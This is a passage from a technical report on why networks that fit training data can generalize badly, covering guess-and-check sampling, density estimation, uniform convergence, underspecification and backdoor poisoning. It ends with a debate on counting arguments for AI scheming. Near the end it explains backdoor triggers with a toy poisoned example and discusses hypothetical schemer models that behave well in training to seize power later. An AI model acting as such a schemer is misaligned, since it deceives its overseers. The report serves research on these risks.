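Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, based on guess-and-check experiments that sampled weights at random and kept the networks that fit the training data. These networks had about the same test accuracy as SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss, so Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalization comes mainly from the architecture and that the implicit bias of SGD is secondary.

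Peleg and Hein traced this result to the starting weights. Using LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, they collected 2,000 networks that fit the images with each method. When they drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the standard Kaiming initialization, which uses smaller weights in layers with more inputs, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

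Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its scores are large too. As soon as SGD fits the 16 images, the loss and its gradients are tiny, and training almost stops while the decision boundary is still close to the training points. Das and colleagues found that large starting weights did similar damage on CIFAR-10. Guess and check is unaffected, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change the predictions of a ReLU network without biases. The original comparison was therefore between random networks and unusually poor SGD networks.

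The two groups also disagree about width. Chiang and colleagues found that among networks with the same normalized loss, wider ones had higher test accuracy. They normalized the loss by dividing each network's output scores by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms before computing cross-entropy. Raw cross-entropy can't be used to compare networks that fit their training data, because scaling up the weights lowers it.

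Peleg and Hein argue that this measure is misleading when comparing networks of different widths. A layer that passes on 100 signals unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10, and one that passes on 4 has a norm of 2, although neither stretches its input. A wide network may therefore need a larger margin to reach the same normalized loss. When they instead normalized by the fastest rate at which the output changes with the input, estimated on the training and test images, the trend reversed. The average accuracy of all accepted networks, which needs no normalization, hardly changed with width, while the accuracy of networks trained with SGD improved.

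Adding layers made guess and check perform worse on test data, and SGD's performance either stayed the same or also got worse. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture but do not claim that it holds for larger training sets.

Another test started SGD from networks found by guess and check. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the final networks were about as good as those trained from ordinary starting weights. So SGD can move away from a zero-error network with mediocre test accuracy if its training loss is not yet low. With weights on the usual scale, a guessed network probably makes low-confidence predictions, and its gradients are still large enough to change it.

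These results are evidence against the claim that SGD merely finds typical fits. On the digits 0 and 7, typical fits make more than four times as many test errors as networks trained with SGD. But typical fits still reach about 83% accuracy, far above the 50% expected from guessing. So even with only 16 training images, networks that fit those images but do no better than guessing on new ones must be a minority.

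### Why more data makes poor fits rarer

Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, give a simple reason why the share of poor fits should fall as the training set grows. A network with an error rate of $E$ on new data classifies $n$ independent examples correctly with probability $(1-E)^n$. If $D(E)$ is the volume of all networks with error rate $E$, whether or not they fit, the average volume of those that fit is

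$$D(E)\,(1-E)^n$$

Suppose that networks with an error rate of 50% are a million times as common as networks with an error rate of 10%. A network with the lower error rate is $(0.9/0.5)^{30}$, or about 46 million, times as likely to fit thirty training examples. Among the networks that fit all thirty, those with the lower error rate are therefore about 46 times as common.

Let $\varepsilon$ be a margin of error, and call a fit bad if its error rate is at least $\varepsilon$ above the lowest the architecture can reach. Martinetz and Martinetz prove that

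$$\frac{\text{average volume of bad fits}}{\text{average volume of all fits}} \le \frac{1}{g}\,e^{-\varepsilon n/2}$$

where $g$ is the share of all networks whose error rate is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the lowest. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a larger network need not have a larger share of bad fits. But it can matter through $g$, which may be extremely small. If $g$ were $10^{-20}$ and $\varepsilon$ were 0.2, the bound would tell us nothing until the training set had about 460 examples.

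The theorem compares averages over many possible training sets. To apply it to the average share of bad fits, Martinetz and Martinetz must assume that this share does not tend to be lower for training sets that more networks fit. They do not prove this assumption, but their experiments agree with it.

In the first experiment, the two classes were overlapping Gaussian clouds in ten dimensions, and even the best possible classifier got 2.28% of new points wrong. A million random networks were drawn to estimate $D(E)$, and guess and check was then used to find 1,000 fitting networks for each training-set size. With 30 training points and a network of 120 weights, more than 75% of the fitting networks had a test error below 20%, and only one in 1,000 had an error slightly above 40%. A network with 1,200 weights gave almost the same results. The estimated $D(E)$ predicted the average test error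 for both network sizes almost exactly.

A third network, with ten hidden layers and 1,020 weights, improved more slowly. Many of its random weight settings put every point in the same class, and settings that fit the training data became so rare that the researchers stopped at 22 training points.

Martinetz and Martinetz also sampled VGG19, a network with about 140 million weights, on photographs of motorcycles and aeroplanes. With 10 training images per class, the sampled networks that fit the training data averaged 75% test accuracy. An earlier study had trained the same network with SGD on 20 images per class and reached up to 95%. Martinetz and Martinetz say that roughly extrapolating their curve to 20 images per class gives a similar accuracy, but they could not sample with that many images.

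These experiments show that bad fits quickly become rare on easy two-class problems, even in a very large network, but not that the typical fit is as good as a trained network. The argument also takes $D(E)$ as given. If the labels were random, every network would have an error rate of 50% on new data, and fitting more training data would not lower it. A full explanation therefore still needs a reason why architectures make useful functions common enough to be selected by fitting the data.

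### Estimating densities without waiting for a lucky guess

Physicists have methods for counting states that random sampling almost never finds. These methods can also estimate the volume of weight space with each combination of training and test performance. The logarithm of that volume is called the entropy, by analogy with physics.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied such a method to a small fully connected network on a spiral dataset. It found that badly overfitted solutions exist but are unlikely to result from training because their entropy is too low.

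In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to four tasks: a spiral dataset, house prices, MNIST and a polymer problem. They used molecular dynamics, which treats the weights like particles moving under forces and so works with ordinary continuous weights. At low training loss, the most common networks generally did as well as or better than networks trained with SGD. This high-entropy advantage, as they call it, supports a strong form of the volume hypothesis, since it implies that a typical fit can match a trained network.

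The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), reports that the advantage is larger in narrower networks and, in one example, disappears once the network is wide enough. This exception matters because networks in practical use are usually much wider than the ones in these studies. Zhang, Shang and colleagues later found an even larger advantage in networks that grok.

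### The Wang–Landau method

Pakman and colleagues wanted to explain why molecular dynamics and guess and check had produced opposite results. They suspected that training set size was responsible, because guess and check had only been feasible with a few dozen images. They therefore studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST and FashionMNIST.

Each weight in these networks can only be $+1$ or $-1$, which makes counting possible because a network with $N$ weights has exactly $2^N$ settings. Let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. (This $g$ is unrelated to the share in the bound above.) With $D$ training images, the test accuracy of the typical fitting network is the value of $Q$ at which $g(D, Q)$ is largest.

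The Wang–Landau method estimates $g$ with a random walk through the settings. It starts with the same guess for every combination, $g = 1$, an empty count of visits $H$, and a factor $f = e \approx 2.718$. It then repeats these steps:

1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights. Pakman and colleagues flipped between 3 and 9.
2. Compute the new network's accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\left(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\right)$. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
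4. For the combination where the walk now stands, multiply $g$ by $f$ and add one visit to $H$.
5. When all combinations have had roughly the same number of visits, reset $H$ to zero and replace $f$ with $\sqrt{f}$.

The walk stops when $f$ is so close to 1 that further steps barely change $g$. Pakman and colleagues stopped theirs when $\log f$ reached $2^{-17}$.

Step 3 steers the walk towards combinations that seem rare so far, and step 4 makes each combination less attractive after every visit. Suppose that 1,000 settings give one test accuracy and only one setting gives another. An ordinary random walk would spend 1,000 times as long at the first accuracy. With steps 3 and 4, the walk visits both accuracies equally often only when the estimates of $g$ match the true ratio of the counts, 1,000 to 1.

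A single walk would take too long to cover the whole range, so Pakman and colleagues divided it into overlapping windows. They ran one walk in each window on its own graphics processor, let neighbouring walks swap networks from time to time, and joined the resulting curves where they overlapped. They also considered only networks with at most five training errors and a ten-percentage-point range of test accuracies that included the peak. The longest run still took 645 hours, or almost four weeks, with nearly a billion steps per walk.

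### From 30 to 600 training images

The base model has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights. The deeper model adds a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. Each cell in the table gives two test accuracies in percent, first for the typical fitting network and then for the same architecture trained with full-batch gradient descent.

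| Dataset and model | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| FashionMNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| FashionMNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| FashionMNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

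For the base model on MNIST, the gap shrinks from 30.2 percentage points at 30 images to 13.5 at 600. It shrinks between these two sizes in all six rows, but the smallest gap at 600 images is still 5.4 points.

Most of the change happens between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the gap grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper model on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues also trained the networks with mini-batches, which usually gave somewhat lower accuracy than full-batch training. When measured against the mini-batch networks, the gap grows slightly from 300 to 600 images in three of the six cases. These increases may be noise, since the trained networks' accuracies vary by several points between runs, but the data don't show the gap declining steadily towards zero.

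The trend looks weaker as a ratio of error rates. With 30 MNIST images, the typical base network makes 1.7 times as many test errors as the one trained with full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rises for the other two MNIST models but falls for all three models on FashionMNIST. Some of the shrinkage in the MNIST gap, measured in percentage points, therefore occurs because both methods make fewer errors with more images.

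With 30 training images, the typical fitting network is arguably a bad global minimum in the comparative sense, because its test accuracy is 21 to 30 percentage points below what gradient descent reaches on the same images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fits that generalize well are always the most common. With 300 or 600 images, the typical fit is mediocre rather than bad.

The density curves also become sharper as the training set grows, so more of the fitting networks have a test accuracy close to the typical value, and networks with very poor or unusually good test accuracy become rarer. Whenever the gap exceeds ten points, the trained network lies outside the range that Pakman and colleagues measured, so they cannot say exactly how rare such networks are. Gradient descent still reaches them, which is good evidence that its implicit bias matters in these experiments.

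Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. This fits their results but may not fully explain why the studies disagree. Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images in their MNIST experiment, which is within the range where Pakman and colleagues still found clear gaps. The studies also differ in their networks, their weights (continuous or binary) and what they count as a fit (low loss or zero error), and any of these differences could contribute to the disagreement.

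The scale is also very small. The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images, a hundred times as many as the largest set in the study, so extrapolating the trend that far would be a guess. Binary weights are unusual too. Pakman and colleagues trained their networks with BinaryConnect, which adjusts ordinary weights but uses only their signs to make predictions.

### When theory favours gradient descent

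Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that guess and check can fail where gradient descent succeeds. They study matrix factorization, a simple model of a deep network. The task is to recover an unknown matrix of low rank from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The learned matrix is a product of $d$ weight matrices,

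$$W = W_d W_{d-1} \cdots W_1$$

where $d$ is the depth and the inner dimension $k$ is the width. Some versions of the model apply a nonlinear function between the factors. The test loss measures errors on combinations of entries that the training measurements leave completely open.

As the width $k$ grows, guess and check becomes no better on this test than a single random draw that ignores the training data. With two layers, each entry of $W$ is a sum of $k$ products of random weights. When $k$ is large, the entries are nearly independent Gaussians, so selecting matrices that match the measurements gives almost no information about unmeasured combinations of entries. For Gaussian weights, the advantage over a single random draw shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small weights recovers the matrix in the linear two-layer case, under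 a standard condition on the measurements.

Depth has the opposite effect. For a linear model with suitably normalized Gaussian weights and a target matrix of rank one, the probability that guess and check fails to generalize falls at least as fast as $1/d$ as the depth $d$ grows. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to a matrix of rank one, so the theorem covers a case where the architecture's bias matches the target. A deep product might do much worse on a target of higher rank.

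Experiments with 5-by-5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements agreed with both results. However, the theorem on width requires an activation function such as tanh that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, so it does not cover ReLU. It also keeps the required closeness of fit the same as width grows, so guess and check might still generalize if wider networks had to fit the data more and more exactly.

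The effect of width is inconsistent across these studies, so they don't support a general rule about network size. Peleg and Hein found that width made almost no difference to typical fits, but in the table above the wider model did slightly better than the base model in five of six cases. As width increases, matrix factorization generalizes worse and the high-entropy advantage weakens.

### When theory favours typical networks

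Other theorems show that typical fits generalize if a small network can explain the data. Buzaglo and colleagues proved this in 2024 for weights that take only a limited set of values. Suppose the weights are binary and setting $k$ of them correctly is enough to compute the true function, whatever the others are. A random draw of the weights then computes that function with probability at least $2^{-k}$, and any draw that computes it fits the training set.

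A network with a test error above $\varepsilon$, by contrast, fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. On average, these poor networks therefore make up at most

$$2^k e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

of all the fits. With $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is below 1% for 740 examples, even if the network has millions of weights in total.

A small network inside a large one can leave many of the large network's weights free. If the units the small network does not need are switched off, their outgoing weights have no effect and can take any value. This argument does not directly apply to continuous weights, because the weights that matter would need exact values, and a random draw has zero probability of hitting them.

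Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this problem by letting each of those weights vary slightly. They switch off the unneeded ReLU units with strongly negative biases and show that the network's output stays within a small tolerance. For weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range, they prove that if a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, a typical fit of width $W$ and depth $D$ has an error rate of at most about

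$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here an error means an output that differs from the true value by more than the tolerance.

For $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The theorem therefore guarantees generalization with far fewer examples than weights, but it requires more than 300,000 examples in this case, so it does not apply to training sets of 30 or 600 images.

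Madhow and Wang also allow some of the training labels to be wrong. The typical network must fit these too, but it can do so with narrow spikes that leave most other inputs unaffected. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed upper bound on the error is roughly that share multiplied by $W$. For a network 1,000 units wide, the guarantee is useful only if fewer than about one in a thousand labels are wrong.

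These theorems are consistent with the result on wide matrix factorization because they require the training set to be large compared with the width, while Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed as the width grows.

### What counts as typical

A fitting network can be called typical only relative to a distribution of weights. In the earlier linear example, the model has weights $(w_1, t)$, and every setting with $w_1 = 1$ fits the single training example. At the new input $(1, 1)$, these settings give the correct sign if $t$ is above −1, so the share that do depends on the distribution of $t$.

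Suppose we draw both weights independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and keep only draws with $w_1$ very close to 1. Because the weights are independent, this selection doesn't change the distribution of $t$. If $t$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, practically all the fits get the new input right. With a standard deviation of 1, about 84% do, and with 10, only about 54% do, which is barely better than guessing. The set of perfect fits is the same each time, so how well a typical one generalizes depends on the distribution we sample from.

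Similarly, even a randomly chosen fit in the sine networks of Mehta and colleagues would probably do little better than chance on new images if the first layer's weights were very large. In ReLU networks without biases, the overall scale of each layer does not affect the predictions, and Peleg and Hein saw no major difference between uniform and Gaussian weights. Scale could matter in networks with biases, because the size of the biases relative to the other weights affects the predictions.

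The definition of a fit also matters. Guess and check accepts any network with zero training error, even if it gets some images right by only a tiny margin, whereas Yang and colleagues required a low training loss. If the weights are limited in size, a low cross-entropy loss forces the scores of the right classes well above the others, and networks with larger margins may generalize better. Estimating the density of the same networks under both definitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from this choice.

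## What a perfect training fit leaves undetermined

Bad global minima limit what we can conclude from a perfect training score. The argument has two premises:

1. Networks that fit the same training set equally well can give different answers on other inputs.
2. The training loss depends only on a network's outputs for the training examples.

Networks that fit the training data perfectly therefore have the same training loss, whether they are right or wrong on other inputs. If training reliably produces networks that generalize well, something other than the loss must be responsible, such as the starting weights, the optimizer, an added penalty or the architecture. The choice of training data also matters, because each new example rules out the networks that get it wrong.

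Two SVHN networks from Huang and colleagues, one normal and one poisoned, show that the first premise is true. Both classified every training image correctly, but the normal network had a test accuracy of 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. Scaling up the last layer can make either network's training loss as small as we like.

Ordinary training rarely produces a bad network, although the same architectures can fit their training data and fail on new images. To predict which solution training will reach, we need evidence about the training procedure as well as a list of possible solutions.

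### Guarantees that cover every network

The existence of bad minima causes trouble for a standard kind of proof in learning theory. A uniform convergence guarantee limits the gap between test error and training error for every function $f$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$ at once:

$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left|\,\text{test error}(f) - \text{training error}(f)\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

A uniform convergence guarantee bounds the generalization gap by $\epsilon$ for every function in a class, with high probability over the random choice of training set. This is convenient because the bound applies whichever function training picks. But if the class contains the poisoned SVHN network, $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.718, although the normal network's gap is only 0.029. Researchers could presumably poison a network for almost any draw of the training set, so a guarantee for the whole architecture would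 be nearly useless. The theorems about typical fits avoid this problem because they allow a small share of the fitting networks to be bad.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that uniform convergence bounds can fail even when the class is restricted to networks that SGD finds. They make the class as small as possible by keeping only the classifiers that the training algorithm produces on a collection of likely training sets. In their examples, every classifier in this class has a test error below some tiny $\epsilon$, yet no uniform bound on the gap between training and test error can be smaller than $1 - \epsilon$.

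Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The first part is $x_1 = 2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $m$ is the number of training examples. The second part is pure noise, with $D$ Gaussian coordinates of variance $32/D$ each. Starting from zero, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives the weights

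$$w_1 = 2mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\, x_{2,i}$$

The classifier is right when its output times $y$ is positive. The first part of the input always contributes $2mu \cdot 2u = 4$ to this product. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 more, because $w_2$ includes that example's noise. On a new example, the noise contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{m/D}$. If $D$ is 1,000 times $m$, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier misclassifies about one new example in 25,000.

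If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the noise contributes about $-32$, the product is about $-28$, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original.

A uniform guarantee has to hold for every classifier in the class on every dataset in the collection, including a classifier trained on one dataset and evaluated on its reversed twin, where the measured error is 100% and the true error is close to zero. The guarantee can exclude a small share of datasets, but they must be the same ones for every classifier. Excluding all these twin pairings would mean discarding half of the datasets, and the theorem allows at most a quarter.

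All the classifiers in this example generalize well, so none of them is a bad global minimum. The uniform guarantee fails because each classifier has an unlucky dataset tied to its own training set. Removing bad minima from the class is therefore not always enough to make such a guarantee useful.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained in the usual way. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They used training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified all of these new points. Its decision boundary ran mostly between the spheres but bent around each training point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds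 functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities.

They also tested existing guarantees on MNIST, using five-layer networks and SGD with one example per step. When the training set grew tenfold, test error fell to about 37% of its previous value, but the guaranteed upper limits rose by a factor of nearly five. These limits depend on norms of the weights, which grew with the training set. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

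The result concerns guarantees that limit the gap in both directions. A purely one-sided guarantee might not be subject to it, though Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to build one with existing tools. The result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for gradient descent with weight decay or other explicit regularization. In the linear example, setting $w_2$ to zero gives a classifier with a useful guarantee, but it is not the classifier that training produced.

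Classical theory proves that uniform convergence is necessary for learning, but this theorem concerns whether a problem is learnable in general. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence can therefore still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution. Nagarajan's *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) similarly notes that an algorithm may generalize well on simple distributions even when the strict conditions for learnability do not hold.

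### Held-out data can expose a bad minimum

For a single finished network, we don't need a guarantee that covers every other network. If developers choose the network without looking at the test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its measured accuracy on $n$ images differs from its true accuracy by more than $t$:

$$P\left(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| > t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

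With 10,000 images, the measurement is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with at least 95% probability. Even with 100 images, the margin is 13.6 points, small enough to distinguish the two SVHN networks easily.

A test set makes it easy to recognize a bad global minimum, which is hard to do from the training score. But it only measures average performance on inputs from the source it was drawn from, so two networks with the same test accuracy can still behave differently on inputs that are rare or missing in the test set.

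### Equal test accuracy, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar accuracy on held-out data. Underspecification matters when these models behave differently in use, and it doesn't require a perfect training fit.

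A model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early data can be used to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ per day with $D = 10$ days and $\beta = 1.2$ per day with $D = 1$ day both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But in the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and only about 1.5% in the second. More early data of the same kind, held out or not, would barely help distinguish the two cases.

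In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They tested the networks on versions of the images altered at the strongest level, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
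| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Accuracy varied between networks more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones, as the confidence intervals for these correlations all included zero.

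Although the networks were equally accurate on the ordinary test images, pairs of them gave different answers on an average of 16% of those images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. Its accuracy on pixelated images varied less than that of the smaller networks, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but on images with changed contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

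All 50 networks share most of the drop from 75.9% to 19.7%, so the choice of seed explains only a small part of the failure on pixelated images. Retraining with new seeds finds only solutions that the ordinary procedure tends to return, so a deliberate search might find networks that differ much more.

The variation can still matter in practice. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, each with a different random seed. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set. Developers could discover this problem by testing on images from that type of camera, but they would have to think of doing so.

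### Spare capacity and backdoors

A backdoor is a more extreme case, in which an attacker makes a network fail on chosen inputs and behave normally on all others. The attacker adds training examples that carry a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and gives them a wrong label. The network learns to produce that label whenever an image contains the trigger. Test accuracy stays high because ordinary test images don't contain it.

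Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a backdoor poisoning attack is possible. They call an input irrelevant if it has no chance of appearing in ordinary data. They define memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a classifier can give any chosen labels while still matching the true classifier on ordinary data.

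A linear classifier with weights $(w_1, t)$ can fit its training data perfectly and still contain a backdoor. Suppose that all ordinary inputs are $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. Their second coordinate is always zero, so they don't constrain $t$. An attacker can use the second coordinate as a trigger by adding the example $(-1, 1)$ with the wrong label $+1$. The weights $(1, 2)$ give outputs of 1, $-1$ and 1 on the three inputs, so they fit the poisoned training set perfectly. They also classify every ordinary input correctly, so no test set of ordinary inputs could reveal the backdoor.

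Manoj and Blum prove that, in their framework, a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if the memorization capacity for inputs with a permitted trigger is at least one. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions with data that occupy only $s$ of them, the capacity is at least $d - s$, which is 1 in the example above. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know where the data lie.

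The capacity is zero if the data fill a solid convex region and the classifier is a linear boundary through the origin. Tilting the boundary enough to misclassify a triggered input would then also misclassify a slice of ordinary inputs, and a large enough test set would reveal those errors.

The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share of a large training set can be tiny. Limiting the size of the weights can help detect the attack. In the example, fitting all three inputs with a margin of at least 1 requires $t \ge 2$ and a weight vector of length at least $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, while the clean data need a length of only 1. If we limit the length to 1, no weights fit the poisoned set with that margin, and the attack shows up in the training loss. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for short triggers.

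These theorems cover two-class classifiers and a learner that may return any classifier with the lowest training error. They do not measure the memorization capacity of real image networks. Such networks easily fit random labels, which suggests that they have plenty of spare capacity, but a backdoor in this framework also requires an attacker to supply the mislabeled examples. Similarly, producing the 28.2% network on SVHN required a poison set.

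### Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

AI safety researchers disagree about whether the number of possible bad solutions is itself a reason to expect one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For example, if only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, a very capable AI will probably have an incompatible goal unless training selects strongly against such goals.

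Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this reasoning to "schemers", AI models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would serve them all, whereas other models need a fairly specific goal to get high reward. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore seem to get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

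Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because training may favour one kind of model even if another kind is more numerous. In his analogy, Bob may choose Mexican food because he prefers it, even if his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which concludes only that scheming deserves substantial probability until someone explains why training would avoid it.

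His gut feeling is that there is about a 25% chance of scheming in a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans and was trained by standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks. He also gives reasons why training might select against schemers, including the burden of the extra reasoning they need.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should always overfit. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitted network can do almost anything outside its training set. There are therefore far more ways to overfit, yet trained networks usually generalize.

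One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}000{,}000}$ functions fit the training set perfectly. By a binomial estimate, only about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of them gets at least half of the other problems right. If training picked one of these functions at random, we would never see a network learn addition from so few examples.

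The swiss-roll experiment is important to their reply because it shows that a network can represent badly overfitted functions and that SGD can still avoid them. Huang and colleagues found such functions at bad minima near SGD's path. The counting argument therefore can't be defended by claiming that networks cannot represent these functions and that we should not count them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every possible outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If the only two outcomes were that an event happens or that it doesn't, every event would have a probability of 50%. Similarly, in the linear example from the previous section, the share of perfect fits that generalize depended on the distribution of weights. Belrose and Pope think this objection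 also defeats the hazy argument, and they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems at 0.1% or less. This is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25%, because his estimate already assumes a capable model with coherent goals.

### Answers to the overfitting comparison

In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the argument. Counting functions treats them all as equally likely, but many more settings of the weights compute simple functions than complicated ones. Counting settings instead can therefore predict that networks generalize, as the theorem for binary weights in the previous section shows.

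This answers the claim that every counting argument predicts overfitting, but it doesn't settle the question about schemers. For that, we would need to know how much of the weight space schemers occupy, and none of the measurements of basins or random networks described in this report included schemers. One commenter argued that simplicity does not rule out arbitrary goals, since a rule such as "pick a goal at random" is simple. Another objected that the raw count no longer matters once we weight the possibilities by simplicity. Almost every guess about a biased coin is wrong, but if 600 of 1,000 tosses come up heads, we can still be confident the true rate is close to 60%.

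The dispute also depends on what a goal is. Belrose and Pope note that someone could apply the principle of indifference to goals but not to behaviour if goals were more fundamental. That would be the case if an AI had a separate "slot" for its goal and a general engine for pursuing it. They think training is unlikely to produce this design, because a network that specializes in its task is more efficient than one that could pursue any goal. In their view, an AI's goal is a description of its patterns of behaviour, so training shapes the goal by shaping the behaviour. Carlsmith also thinks a "messy" mixture of goals and habits is likely and would make some routes to scheming harder, but he does not conclude that it makes the chance of scheming negligible.

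Another answer is that people chose today's architectures and training methods partly because they generalize. Their success may reflect decades of work on overfitting, and nobody has yet done comparable work on scheming. This is a good reason not to assume that unfamiliar problems will go away without similar effort. But Zhang and colleagues' Inception network generalized well without weight decay or augmentation, so generalization does not depend entirely on techniques added to improve it.

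### Which side the evidence on bad minima supports

The findings on poisoned networks confirm that many bad solutions exist, which is a premise of the counting argument, and that training can still avoid them, as Belrose and Pope say. Good networks have larger basins, which is evidence against treating every solution as equally likely but also suggests that a count weighted by basin volume could be informative.

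Even a weighted count can give the wrong prediction. With the smallest training sets that Pakman and colleagues used, counting weights would have predicted a much worse network than gradient descent produced. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that we need to study the optimizer, although the optimizer's bias might favour the worse solution in another task.

The random-label experiments give more support to Carlsmith's point that if the result of training depends strongly on its path, a schemer-like goal that appears early could become locked in. Vanilla SGD stayed close to the bad starting weights that Liu and colleagues gave it. But the full training recipe removed the effect of those weights, and the researchers had to create them deliberately, so the experiments show only that a bad start can persist under some training methods.

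Belrose and Pope claim that networks "almost always learn genuine patterns in the training set". Grokking weakens this claim, since Power and colleagues' transformers memorized their training data long before they generalized, if they generalized at all. But these were small networks trained on artificial tasks, and most image networks generalize reasonably well as soon as they fit their data.

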